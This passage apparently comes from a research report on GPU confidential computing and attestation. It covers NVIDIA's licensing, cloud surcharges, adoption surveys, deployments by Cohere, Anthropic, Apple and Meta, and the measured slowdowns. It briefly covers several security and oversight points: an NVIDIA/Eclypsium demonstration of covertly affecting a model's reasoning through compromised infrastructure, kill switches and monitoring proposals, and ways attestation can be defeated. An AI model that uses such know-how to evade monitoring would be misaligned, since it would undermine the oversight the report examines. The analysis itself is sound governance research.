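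NVIDIA has loosened its rules on how often providers must refresh cached data. Some providers keep local copies of reference values and revocation answers instead of asking NVIDIA each time. In November 2025, NVIDIA required them to refresh these copies at least every 24 hours or warn end users that the data were stale. The 2026 terms drop that deadline and instead require providers to publish how often they refresh. Providers must still pass on news of revocations promptly. A provider could apparently refresh once a week if it published that interval, and a relying party would have to check the provider's documentation to know how old a "not revoked" answer might be.

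### API keys and rate limits

NVIDIA's attestation services were once open to anyone. An IETF wiki page records an April 2025 request that carried no credentials and still received reference values for the firmware of an NVIDIA network card. Later that year, NVIDIA announced that from 15 August it would require an API key, a code that identifies the caller's account. It also said it would offer both free research access and commercial licences.

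The notice is unclear about whether callers without a key would still have access. NVIDIA describes keys as a requirement but also warns that it will limit the rate of requests without one, which suggests that anonymous access would continue at a slower pace. It gives no figure for the limit. There seems to be no public record of how NVIDIA carried out the change or whether it kept to the date. The 2026 terms are consistent with a system of accounts, since NVIDIA now says it needs a customer's name, email address and entitlement to deliver the product.

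A slow service would probably be adequate for someone who checks a few GPUs a day. It would be too slow for a provider that starts thousands of confidential VMs, so the limit would push that provider towards an account and a licence even if anonymous access still worked.

### No published licence price

NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish a price for the licence. The 2026 terms mention only "applicable fees", which are listed in each customer's order form. Some NVIDIA products built on attestation are free, including its fleet-monitoring service, but they don't replace the commercial licence for companies that need it.

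The closest public price is for a different product, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's general package of AI software. NVIDIA lists it in cloud marketplaces at $1 per GPU per hour, or $8,760 for a GPU that runs all year, and offers custom quotes for subscriptions of one to three years. NVIDIA's parent agreement lists AI Enterprise and confidential computing as separate products, each with its own terms, so this price gives at most a rough idea of what a confidential computing licence costs.

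According to NVIDIA's licensing guide, each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL card comes with a five-year AI Enterprise subscription. The guide doesn't mention confidential computing, so companies that already own these cards can't assume the subscription covers commercial attestation.

AMD does not appear to publish a comparable licence or fee for attestation. The published charges that involve its technology come from Google, which adds a surcharge for VMs protected by AMD processors.

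### Google's surcharge, worked out

Google is the easiest seller to check because it publishes its rates. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* adds a flat hourly amount for each virtual CPU (vCPU), each gibibyte of memory and each H100, on top of the ordinary price of the machine. The price tracker *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-1g* confirms the shape of the machine: one H100, 26 vCPUs and 234 GB of memory. At the on-demand rates, the surcharge is

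26 × $0.0025498 + 234 × $0.000222034 + $0.979655 ≈ $1.10 an hour.

The GPU accounts for about 89% of that. In June 2026 the ordinary machine cost $11.06 an hour in Iowa, so the surcharge added 9.9% to the base price. The surcharge is the same everywhere, so it adds only 8.8% in Ohio and 7.8% in the Netherlands, where machines cost more.

The $1.10 surcharge is only a list figure, because Google rents confidential H100s only through Spot and Flex-start, where both the surcharge and the base price of the machine are lower. The Flex-start base price below comes from Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, which Google planned to update in November 2026, so the surcharge's share of that price may have changed since. The other two base prices are for Iowa.

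| Way of buying | Surcharge per hour | Ordinary machine per hour | Surcharge as share of base price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand (not sold in confidential form) | $1.10 | $11.06 | 9.9% |
| Flex-start | $0.51 | $4.79 | 10.7% |
| Spot | $0.44 | $2.55 | 17.2% |

Google Cloud caps a Flex-start run at seven days. A customer who used all seven would pay about $805 for the machine and $86 for confidential mode.

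Google seems to have set the on-demand surcharge at 10% of the machine's price, rather than basing it on what the feature costs to provide. CloudPrice's *a3-highgpu-1g* lists the cheapest ordinary machine at $8,014.71 a month, and the surcharge over a 730-hour month is $801.47, a tenth of that almost to the cent. Such a mark-up would also explain why the surcharge is a higher share of the Spot price. The Spot surcharge is 60% below the on-demand one, the smallest discount Google promises for Spot, and apparently didn't follow the machine's own Spot price down to 77% below on-demand.

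Google's CPU rates don't rise with the strength of the protection either. On its N2D machines, which support both of AMD's technologies, the older and weaker SEV costs about $0.0055 per vCPU-hour, about twice as much as SEV-SNP at $0.0028.

A percentage mark-up could still include money that Google passes on to NVIDIA. The best evidence comes from the confidential G4, which has the smaller Blackwell card. During its preview, Google Cloud waived a "Confidential Computing surcharge" and an "NVIDIA license fee", and said both would apply from general availability. The confidential G4 became generally available in August 2026, but Google's price list gives no rate for it.

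The missing rate could matter a lot because the G4 is much cheaper, at $2.25 an hour through Flex-start. A 10% surcharge would add about 23 cents an hour, while a flat licence fee of $1 an hour, the same as NVIDIA charges for AI Enterprise, would add 44%. Nothing the two companies have published rules out either.

### Azure lists no surcharge

Microsoft sells a confidential H100 machine and an ordinary one with the same number of vCPUs, the same memory and the same GPU. In late 2026, CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* listed the confidential machine at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region, and its *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* listed the ordinary one at the same price. A year earlier, CloudOptimo's *VM Type* and *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* also gave $6.98 for both machines in that region.

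In some other regions the confidential machine was cheaper. In West Europe in late 2025 it cost $8.90, against $9.08 for the ordinary one. In South Central US it cost $7.89 in November 2026, while the latest identifiable price for the ordinary machine was $8.38, from December 2025. The second comparison is weaker because the prices are almost a year apart, but these lists show no sign of a surcharge.

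So customers can get attestation without an extra charge on the invoice. Because Microsoft offers the feature commercially, it would ordinarily need NVIDIA's licence. It may absorb the fee, spread it over all its H100 customers, or have negotiated different terms, but its list prices can't show which.

According to CloudPrice, the confidential machine has no accelerated networking and can carry out at most 30,000 uncached disk operations a second, against 100,000 for the ordinary machine. It does have a larger temporary disk. For a job that reads a lot of stored data, a customer gets a less capable machine for the same money, before counting any time lost to encryption.

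### Fewer machines, regions and discounts

Azure customers who want a confidential H100 machine face limited choice more than a higher price. CloudPrice lists the ordinary H100 machine in 28 regions and the confidential one in four, up from the two that NVIDIA reported at launch. Microsoft offers the confidential series in one size, with a single GPU, while the ordinary family also has machines with twice the vCPUs and memory. A company whose data must stay in Japan or India can rent an ordinary H100 there but may not find a confidential one.

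A limited choice of locations can also raise the price directly. In Europe, Google sells the confidential H100 only in the Netherlands, where an ordinary Spot machine cost $2.55 an hour in June 2026. The surcharge for confidential mode raises that to $2.99. The ordinary machine cost $2.20 in Belgium, so a European customer who would otherwise rent there pays 36% more for confidential mode. Almost half of the difference comes from the more expensive location.

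Customers who rent confidential H100s also lose long-term discounts. According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine pricing*, a customer who commits to GPUs for one or three years gets a lower rate but must also reserve the machines, and Google Cloud doesn't allow reservations for confidential H100s. An ordinary H100 machine in Iowa costs about $4.86 an hour on a three-year commitment, with guaranteed capacity. The confidential one costs about $5.30 an hour through Flex-start, and the customer has to wait for it and give it up after a week at most. For a company that runs a service all year, this is a much bigger drawback than the 51-cent surcharge.

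These limits don't seem to be an unavoidable result of the technology. Lugani and Narjala write that Google offers the confidential G4, which customers can reserve, in every region where it sells the ordinary one. Google hasn't explained the H100 restrictions, which could reflect low demand, a shortage of H100s or the difficulty of adding confidential mode to an older type of machine.

### What large buyers pay

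Large customers seldom pay list prices. Google notes that its published Flex-start prices exclude negotiated discounts, and that using confidential VMs doesn't affect contractual discounts on the underlying machines. It is unclear whether those discounts also reduce the surcharge. If they don't, a customer with 30% off the Flex-start machine price would pay a premium of 15% instead of 10.7%. A customer with enough bargaining power might get the surcharge waived.

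List prices are even less informative about the companies that matter most for safety verification. A developer that trains frontier models in its own data centre pays no cloud surcharge, and its licence terms with NVIDIA would be in a private order form. NVIDIA might charge such a company per GPU, agree a lump sum, or include the licence in a large hardware purchase. A regulator therefore can't use Google's 10% surcharge to work out what it would cost to have every GPU in a large training cluster attest.

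## What sellers promise and what buyers want

There seem to be no public sales figures for attested accelerators, and prices don't show who buys attestation or why, so the evidence about demand comes from sales material, surveys and named deployments. Sales material shows what a company thinks buyers will pay for, but is much less reliable on what the product does. Surveys record buyers' own answers, but sellers or their industry group paid for the main ones. Deployments are the best evidence because somebody had to build or buy the system, though public information about them usually comes from the companies involved.

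Most of this evidence suggests that buyers want to keep customers' data or model weights secret. Almost nobody seems to be buying attestation so that an outsider can check how an AI developer behaves.

### The sales claims, and what attestation can support

Sellers have promised privacy from the cloud operator since before the products existed. In March 2022, Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* promised protection from "cloud operators, malicious admins, and privileged software". Microsoft's *Preview* (2023), the notice that opened its confidential H100 machines to early users, also promised protection from "unauthorized operator access".

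Attestation supports much of this claim. The CPU's report shows that the customer's VM runs in protected memory, and the GPU's report shows a genuine chip with debugging off. Neither report would reveal that the operator's staff had opened the server and attached a probe. Even *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), a white paper written to promote the technology, advises IT managers to choose reputable providers with good physical security because of "open-chassis physical attacks". A customer who follows that advice still trusts the operator to some extent.

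By June 2026 the promise had grown, with NVIDIA telling users of Apple's AI services that "no one, not even the system's builders, can look at their data". Attestation can't establish that without someone also reading the code, because the builders write the software that the hardware measures. If that software sent them a copy of every prompt, the measurements would still match the expected values.

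Protection of model weights is a newer selling point, which NVIDIA promotes heavily. In March 2026 it called theft by the owner of the infrastructure "the biggest risk" for model providers. Its solution is the same key release as in the hospital example, applied to weights instead of scans. NVIDIA says the model stays encrypted until the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure". This is an overstatement, because a machine can pass every check while running firmware with an exploitable flaw.

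Hardware attestation is meant to let AI companies sell models that run on their customers' machines. NVIDIA has a reference design for this, aimed at vendors of frontier models. The customer keeps its data on its own machines and pays less for metered access, while the vendor keeps control of the weights. If this works, it opens a market that AI companies now mostly avoid for fear of theft, which gives them a reason to pay for attestation that holds up even against the owner of the facility housing the hardware.

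Sellers differ in how much they promise about regulatory compliance. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026), an April white paper for US government agencies, says the technology supports compliance with rules on health records, tax data and criminal justice information. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* goes further and says, "In many cases regulation requires the use of confidential computing". The industry's own survey report relies on the example of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms. In the passage that Bues quotes, DORA requires high standards for data "at rest, in use or in transit" but leaves the firm to choose the technology.

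A graphic in NVIDIA's material on the H100 also presents confidential training as "proof of regulatory compliance". An attestation report could help a hospital show that it had protected its patients' records on a given machine, but not that it had the right to use them or had deleted them on time.

Data sovereignty can mean two things. One is data residency, the requirement to keep data in a particular country. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists "Sovereign AI" among the main uses and connects it with residency. But NVIDIA's GPU verdict has no location field, so the verdict alone can't confirm residency. Sovereignty can also mean that a foreign government can't get the data by pressuring the cloud provider. Attestation helps with this if the customer keeps the key somewhere the provider doesn't control, because a provider under a court order could then hand over only ciphertext.

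The broadest claims are about trust. In June 2026 Patil and Lagar-Cavilla described confidential computing as a "foundational element for building trust in AI systems", and Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* argues that "trustworthy AI requires a trustworthy cloud". Both statements are defensible if trust means confidence that the host isn't reading the data. But many readers will take "trustworthy AI" to mean a model that is accurate, fair or safe, and attestation provides no evidence of these qualities.

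AMD's small print qualifies its claims more carefully than most of the marketing in this field. A footnote to its public-sector paper warns that server makers or cloud providers must enable the security features before they work, and that the features vary between generations of processor. AMD's (2026) brochure for its MI350P accelerator adds that some technologies "may require third-party enablement or activation" and that no product can be completely secure. A cloud customer therefore has to ask the provider which features are enabled. An inspector with a list of a developer's chips has a bigger problem, because the model names alone wouldn't show which machines can attest.

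### What "using" means in the surveys

The 75% adoption figure comes from a white paper Bues wrote for the analyst firm IDC. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include several of the sellers, paid for the paper. In July 2025, IDC surveyed 600 people of manager rank or above in seven countries, at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. It gave them a definition of confidential computing and asked which stage of adoption best described their organisation.

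| Sector | Respondents | In production | Piloting or testing | Planning within 24 months | No active plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 100 | 37% | 58% | 3% | 2% |
| Healthcare | 100 | 29% | 64% | 5% | 2% |
| Government | 100 | 21% | 73% | 1% | 5% |
| Other | 300 | 8% | 48% | 34% | 10% |
| All | 600 | 18% | 57% | 19% | 6% |

Bues reports that 75% of organisations are "already using" confidential computing, but this figure combines production use with pilots. Only 18% of organisations used it in production, and three-quarters of the reported users were still testing it. The paper's conclusion also gives 75% as the share "either piloting or planning deployment", which is a different group of almost the same size.

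Even 18% is probably too high for organisations in general. Everyone in the sample helped to specify or develop systems that handle confidential or regulated data every week, and half worked in finance, healthcare or government. Outside those sectors the figure was 8%. Some answers in the "other" group also look doubtful: 24% were not very familiar with confidential computing or had never come across it, yet only 10% reported no plans for it. So at least 14% of that group reported using or planning to use a technology they knew little or nothing about.

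The adoption question didn't separate GPUs from CPUs, so a company with one database in a confidential VM would count as a user. By then, Microsoft had sold confidential H100 machines as a standard product for less than a year, and Google's became generally available only on the last day of that month. Most of the production use was therefore probably on CPUs alone, so the survey provides little evidence about demand for attested accelerators.

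The survey's results on obstacles are more useful. The most common challenge or risk was "validating attestation chains of trust", chosen by 84.5% of respondents, followed by the view that this is a niche technology with few proven uses (78%) and a lack of skilled staff (75%). Only 21% chose lost performance, a worry NVIDIA addresses by advertising 98% of normal speed. The sponsor has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of validation, so that result deserves some weight. Buyers apparently like the encryption but struggle to check attestations, which is what an outside inspector would most need to do.

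The finding on DORA is much weaker. Bues reports that 77% of respondents were more likely to consider confidential computing because of DORA, and calls compliance a "strategic imperative", but two-thirds of them had answered "a little more likely". Only 100 of the 600 respondents worked in financial services, and only 165 were in France or Germany, the two EU countries surveyed, so DORA can't have applied directly to most respondents. The paper is also inconsistent in places. One chart shows 27% of organisations using or considering fully homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, but a table in the appendix gives 33% for what appears to be the same question.

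Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025), the press release about the survey from the consortium's parent organisation, announced "accelerating adoption". A single survey can't show acceleration because it has no earlier measurement to compare with. The same month, Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reported that the analyst firm Gartner had named confidential computing a top strategic technology trend for 2026, which is a market forecast rather than a count of buyers.

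Fortanix, which sells confidential computing, published a survey of 1,000 executives in 2025. It found that 97% of companies planned to buy or build generative AI and 87% of security executives reported a breach. Buyers therefore have reasons to worry about their data, but these figures don't show that they have chosen attestation as the remedy.

### Regulated firms: mostly trials

The first named customers for confidential GPUs were running experiments. D365 Hub's *Announcing Azure confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs in Preview*, a copy of Microsoft's 2023 announcement, includes endorsements from the software company SAP and the Royal Bank of Canada. SAP's head of security for distributed systems praised an earlier preview on A100 GPUs. His team had used it for what he called "our experiment" and planned to extend the research to the H100. The bank had worked with Microsoft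 on confidential computing since the technology's early days. Microsoft chose these quotations, and the one from SAP describes research rather than a running service.

When the machines went on general sale in September 2024, *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommended them for small to medium-sized models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. This recommendation fits the limit of one GPU per machine.

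With a more recent product, customers don't have to assemble the technology themselves. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its dedicated hosting service in September. The service combines Intel or AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, and Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can see a customer's data. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the customer's software checks an attestation from Intel's verification service before it sends anything. Cohere acknowledges in the primer that physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing, remain a risk.

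Cohere charges nothing extra for attestation. It may see attestation as a way to win customers from rivals, or it may doubt that customers would pay more for it. Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that every response comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system repeats the verification for each request or does it only once, when the machine starts. A check done only at startup would miss any later changes.

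Cohere had good timing, because that month, Kerner writes, NVIDIA, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. NVIDIA moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work. This is better evidence of demand for privacy than any survey answer, because the companies gave up some use of leading models to protect their data. But nothing in Kerner's report suggests that they asked for attestation.

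OpenAI has tried to address the same worry by other means. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across many related requests. Either the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted under keys that the customer controls. Software examines the content and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and OpenAI's staff never see the text. The August announcement doesn't mention attestation. Without it, customers have to take OpenAI's word that the software reports only what OpenAI describes.

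### What the AI labs want for themselves

AI developers are buyers too, and they mostly want to stop anyone stealing their weights. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures for the industry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the measure that concerns accelerators is that GPUs should be able to prove their identity cryptographically, and weights should stay encrypted until a GPU loads them.

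OpenAI has said little in public about its progress. In its 2025 security plans for data centres abroad, it referred back to the proposal and promised to keep control over who can access its models. It has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to bring hardware suppliers into line with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". Both show that OpenAI still wants the technology, but not that it runs frontier models on attested GPUs.

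Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives two aims, protecting model weights and proving that user data stays private. It accompanied a longer paper, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with the security company Pattern Labs. Because not every accelerator supports confidential computing, the design puts a small program called a loader in its own VM. The loader is the only part that handles decrypted data. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. A separate key server checks the loader's attestation before releasing the decryption keys. Most of the serving software stays outside this protected part, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection.

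The design currently depends on trust in the cloud provider. Anthropic writes that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, and that for now it relies on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. This leaves the design exposed to the infrastructure's owner, the attacker NVIDIA's marketing describes. Anthropic calls its work early and asks chip designers who haven't yet built in confidential computing to consider doing so.

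Two ideas in the post could matter beyond security. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties approve the trusted code and run their own key servers. This is meant to give users stronger guarantees of confidentiality, but an outside body with such a server could also withhold a key, a power inspectors ordinarily lack. Anthropic also suggests that the loader might one day run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for danger.

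There is little other evidence of labs using the technology. NVIDIA's own page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, names Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI as using confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises, but it doesn't give the number of machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE that ties weights to particular hardware. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a 2025 forum post, gave about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch attested services for users by mid-2027. Neither appears to have done so yet.

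### Apple and Meta

The most demanding deployments are consumer services. A phone user can't negotiate a contract or visit a data centre, so the phone has to check the server automatically. Apple's Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips from 2024 until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google's data centres.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* is more cautious than NVIDIA's announcement of the same project. Apple writes that it does "not rely solely" on confidential computing to stop attacks by people with privileged access to the host. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on the machine, including software outside the confidential VM, and it publishes the binaries. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so an attacker who extracted one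 vendor's key still could not forge a complete set of evidence.

Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. New entries can only be added at the end, so nobody can quietly swap or remove a machine from the record. This would partly solve a problem for an inspector, who can't request a report from an undeclared machine. But the ledger covers only the machines that serve Apple's users, and Google could run any number of others. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users didn't have all of them.

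Meta's system is closer to the regulator's situation because Meta both operates the machines and writes the software. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that summarises messages or suggests replies without letting Meta read them. The user's phone requests an attestation from the server and compares its measurements with a list of approved programs that a third party keeps. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address so Meta can't steer a particular person's messages to a machine it has tampered with. Meta promised to publish the software images so researchers could examine them.

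Meta lists its own insiders among the possible attackers and concedes that physical attacks may defeat the protection or "present compromised hosts as legitimate". It relies on ordinary data-centre security to reduce that risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) also reports a software flaw, fixed before launch, that let attestation pass despite unmeasured inputs.

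In May 2026 Meta built a second product on the same system. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports Meta's promise that even the company would not be able to see the conversations. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* likewise describes an environment "that even Meta can't see", without the earlier post's caveat beside the claim. The caveat was still needed with this hardware. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the service uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the type of confidential VM that Microsoft rents out with its H100s.

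WhatsApp shows that a large AI company will let outsiders check the software in its data centres when its customers care enough about the result. Meta still decides what to promise and which machines the promise covers. A phone can confirm that approved software will handle a message, but the check doesn't cover Meta's other servers, including those that train its models.

### Does anyone sell it for safety?

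None of the four main sellers appears to market attestation as a way for regulators or treaty partners to check AI developers. Bues lists 16 uses for confidential computing, such as joint analysis of several hospitals' data and the management of users' personal keys. The closest to checking developers is "general security of AI systems", which means protecting developers against theft or manipulation of their models and against poisoned training data.

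Sellers do mention audits, but the audits that AMD and Cohere describe check how data is handled. AMD lists "auditability" as a benefit for government agencies, which could use attestation logs to help show that they had handled citizens' data properly. Cohere plans to release the software behind its encrypted service so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak prompts. Cohere's plan is still a useful precedent because it would let outsiders connect a measurement to code they had read, which a safety inspector would also need to do.

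The nearest thing to safety marketing is *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, October 2026), which presents work by NVIDIA and the firmware security company Eclypsium under the heading "Trusted Infrastructure for Safe and Secure AI". The two companies demonstrated how an attacker who compromised the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by ordinary security tools. That is a real safety concern, but the product would protect a developer from intruders and wouldn't help anyone check the developer.

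Some interest in safety functions comes from the labs. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports a 2025 talk in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in AI clusters, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and secure execution in processors and accelerators. A developer would apply these controls to its own models, as with Anthropic's classifier signature. Governance researchers are the main advocates of using TEEs for outside oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that confidential VMs can run ordinary software, whereas producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

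## The measured cost in speed

In published tests on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, confidential mode reduces a model's speed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. The GPU does arithmetic about as fast as before, but moving commands and data to the GPU and between GPUs takes longer. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the customer's software. Most of the tests measure inference, the use of a finished model, in tokens per second. These tokens are short pieces of text, not the signed tokens that verifiers issue.

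*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports the most carefully controlled comparison. Khan, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential AI, which sells protected systems, used one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs. They ran each job with protection on and off, using the same GPUs, disks and model files. Protection meant both confidential mode on the GPU and a TDX virtual machine on the CPU, so the results measure the combined slowdown from both.

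| Job | GPUs | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), well configured | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, well configured | 4 | 1.5% |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, software as shipped | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 12% |
| Training, 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 8 | 10% |
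| Training, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 19% |

Inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed when well configured and 30 to 40% with stock software. The paper's main figure for training, 10 to 13%, leaves out the run with 8-bit numbers. Each step in that run took 24% longer, which the table lists as 19% less work per hour. Protection did not raise power use, and it took up about 0.7 GB of memory on a GPU with 183 GB available.

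### A toll on every command

The CPU orders the GPU to run small programs, and each order is called a kernel launch. A language model can need hundreds of launches for each step of text generation. In confidential mode, every launch passes through an encrypted command channel. Confidential AI measured 15.7 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) per launch in this mode, about 12 µs more than the 3.45 µs measured without it.

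The company also wrote a small probe that imitates one step of text generation with 181 launches. Protection lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 µs, or about 21 µs per launch. The paper attributes the whole slowdown to the 12 µs delay per launch, but that accounts for only about 2,200 of the 3,714 µs added, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. The delay probably varies with the setup, since the paper calls 12 µs a minimum and reports 31 µs per launch with eight GPUs in one protected group.

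A CUDA graph can reduce the slowdown by recording a series of launches once, so that the CPU can then start the whole series with a single command. When the probe put all 181 launches into one graph, the slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Ordinary serving software gets only part of this benefit. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, splits its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 launches per step. In Confidential AI's test, it lost a third of its speed when handling eight requests at once.

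Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, attribute the slowdown to small data copies instead. They work for Phala, another seller of confidential computing, and tested a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests. At each step, vLLM made six small copies from the CPU to the GPU. A copy that normally took 32 µs took 1,389 µs under protection, and these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that protection added to the profiled run. Yin and Wang rule out launches as the cause, partly because running without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected machines equally.

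That last result conflicts with another seller's. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead in tests at their company, Tinfoil. The number of requests might explain part of the disagreement, since a larger batch makes each step longer, so a fixed delay per launch adds proportionally less. But all three companies find that the GPU computes at close to full speed and that frequent small exchanges with the CPU cause significant delays.

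Serving software normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending back the last token. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for that copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle between steps, which adds to the slowdown. Yin and Wang found that vLLM's default scheduling, which relies on this overlap, reduced output on the B300 in this mode. Switching it off with one setting raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 without protection, cutting the loss from 21% to 9%. Confidential AI instead moved the waiting to a separate CPU thread, which nearly eliminated the loss on a single GPU.

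NVIDIA has added similar changes to some serving software, but according to Confidential AI, they are not yet standard in the versions most people install. Verma and Drean point out that this falls short of the promise that customers can move existing software into confidential mode without changing it.

### Traffic between GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, the software often splits each layer across several, which must combine their partial results after every layer. On Blackwell, confidential mode encrypts this traffic, which travels over NVLink. Confidential AI found that encrypted links carried 10 to 18% less data per second and that a small message took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. It attributes the entire slowdown in training to this traffic and says software can't remove it.

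Verma and Drean doubt that encryption is the main reason for the delay. They compared eight B300s with eight H200s, whose NVLink traffic stays unencrypted in confidential mode. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 µs to each small exchange on the B300s and 9 to 13 µs on the H200s. If encryption on the wire caused the delay, the H200s should not have shown it. Verma and Drean suspect set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect. On large transfers, the B300s kept 89% of their normal bandwidth and the H200s 94%, so encryption may still slow those a little.

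Blackwell GPUs also have to add up the partial results themselves and send more traffic to one another. NVLink switches can normally do the additions, but on Blackwell they are outside the protected area and are not allowed access to unencrypted data.

Customers can reduce the slowdown by splitting a model across fewer GPUs. Confidential AI's four-GPU setup produced 94% as many tokens as the eight-GPU one, with about half the slowdown. Longer answers also help, because reading the prompt causes the heaviest traffic and happens only once per request. With the prompt length fixed, the slowdown fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The slowdown was much larger when Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a large model, on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. With one to four requests at a time, the machine ran at 43 to 52% of its normal speed.

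Their training results are also worse than Confidential AI's. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model ran 18% below normal speed on H200s and 21% below on B300s. With LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains only a small set of added weights, the slowdowns were 32% and 30%. The GPU does less arithmetic per step with LoRA, so the fixed overheads take up a larger share of the time. The two companies used different models and training software, and we can't tell from their results which of these explains the gap.

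### NVIDIA's 98%

An NVIDIA post on confidential inference gives 14 results for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server, with prompts of two lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, or 3.9% on average. Only two of the 14 results reached 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%", but the line under the post's headline omits "up to".

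These figures are consistent with Confidential AI's well-configured results, and NVIDIA got them in a similar way, by patching two pieces of serving software. So 98% is close to the best case for tuned software, and a customer who only turns on confidential mode may get much less. NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token, but the table leaves it out. Chatbot users notice that delay, and in Confidential AI's test of unpatched software it rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds under a heavy load.

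Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) presents its results even more favourably, opening with the GPU's arithmetic, which ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The paper that the post summarises found losses of 13 to 27% when serving actual models.

### Outside tests, mostly on Hopper

Tests by people who don't sell the technology seem to cover only the older Hopper chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested the single-H100 machine that Google rents out. They work at Anonym, a Mozilla company, and so are closer to customers than to sellers. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, as percentages of the protected speed. As percentages of normal speed, the measure used elsewhere in this section, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. With protection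 on, the larger model also reached its maximum output at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a company that tested only under light load could buy too few machines.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller losses, of 4.4 to 7.5%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on H100s rented from Microsoft. The researchers work at ETH Zurich, though Intel supported the research. Their machines had AMD CPUs, while Google's have Intel ones, and the models and loads also differed, so it is unclear why the losses in one study were two or three times those in the other.

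*EnclaveX* reports a throughput overhead of 35 to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, highest for single requests. The delay between tokens rose by similar percentages, which suggests that the throughput figures, too, are percentages of the protected speed. If so, the machine lost roughly 26 to 39% of its normal speed.

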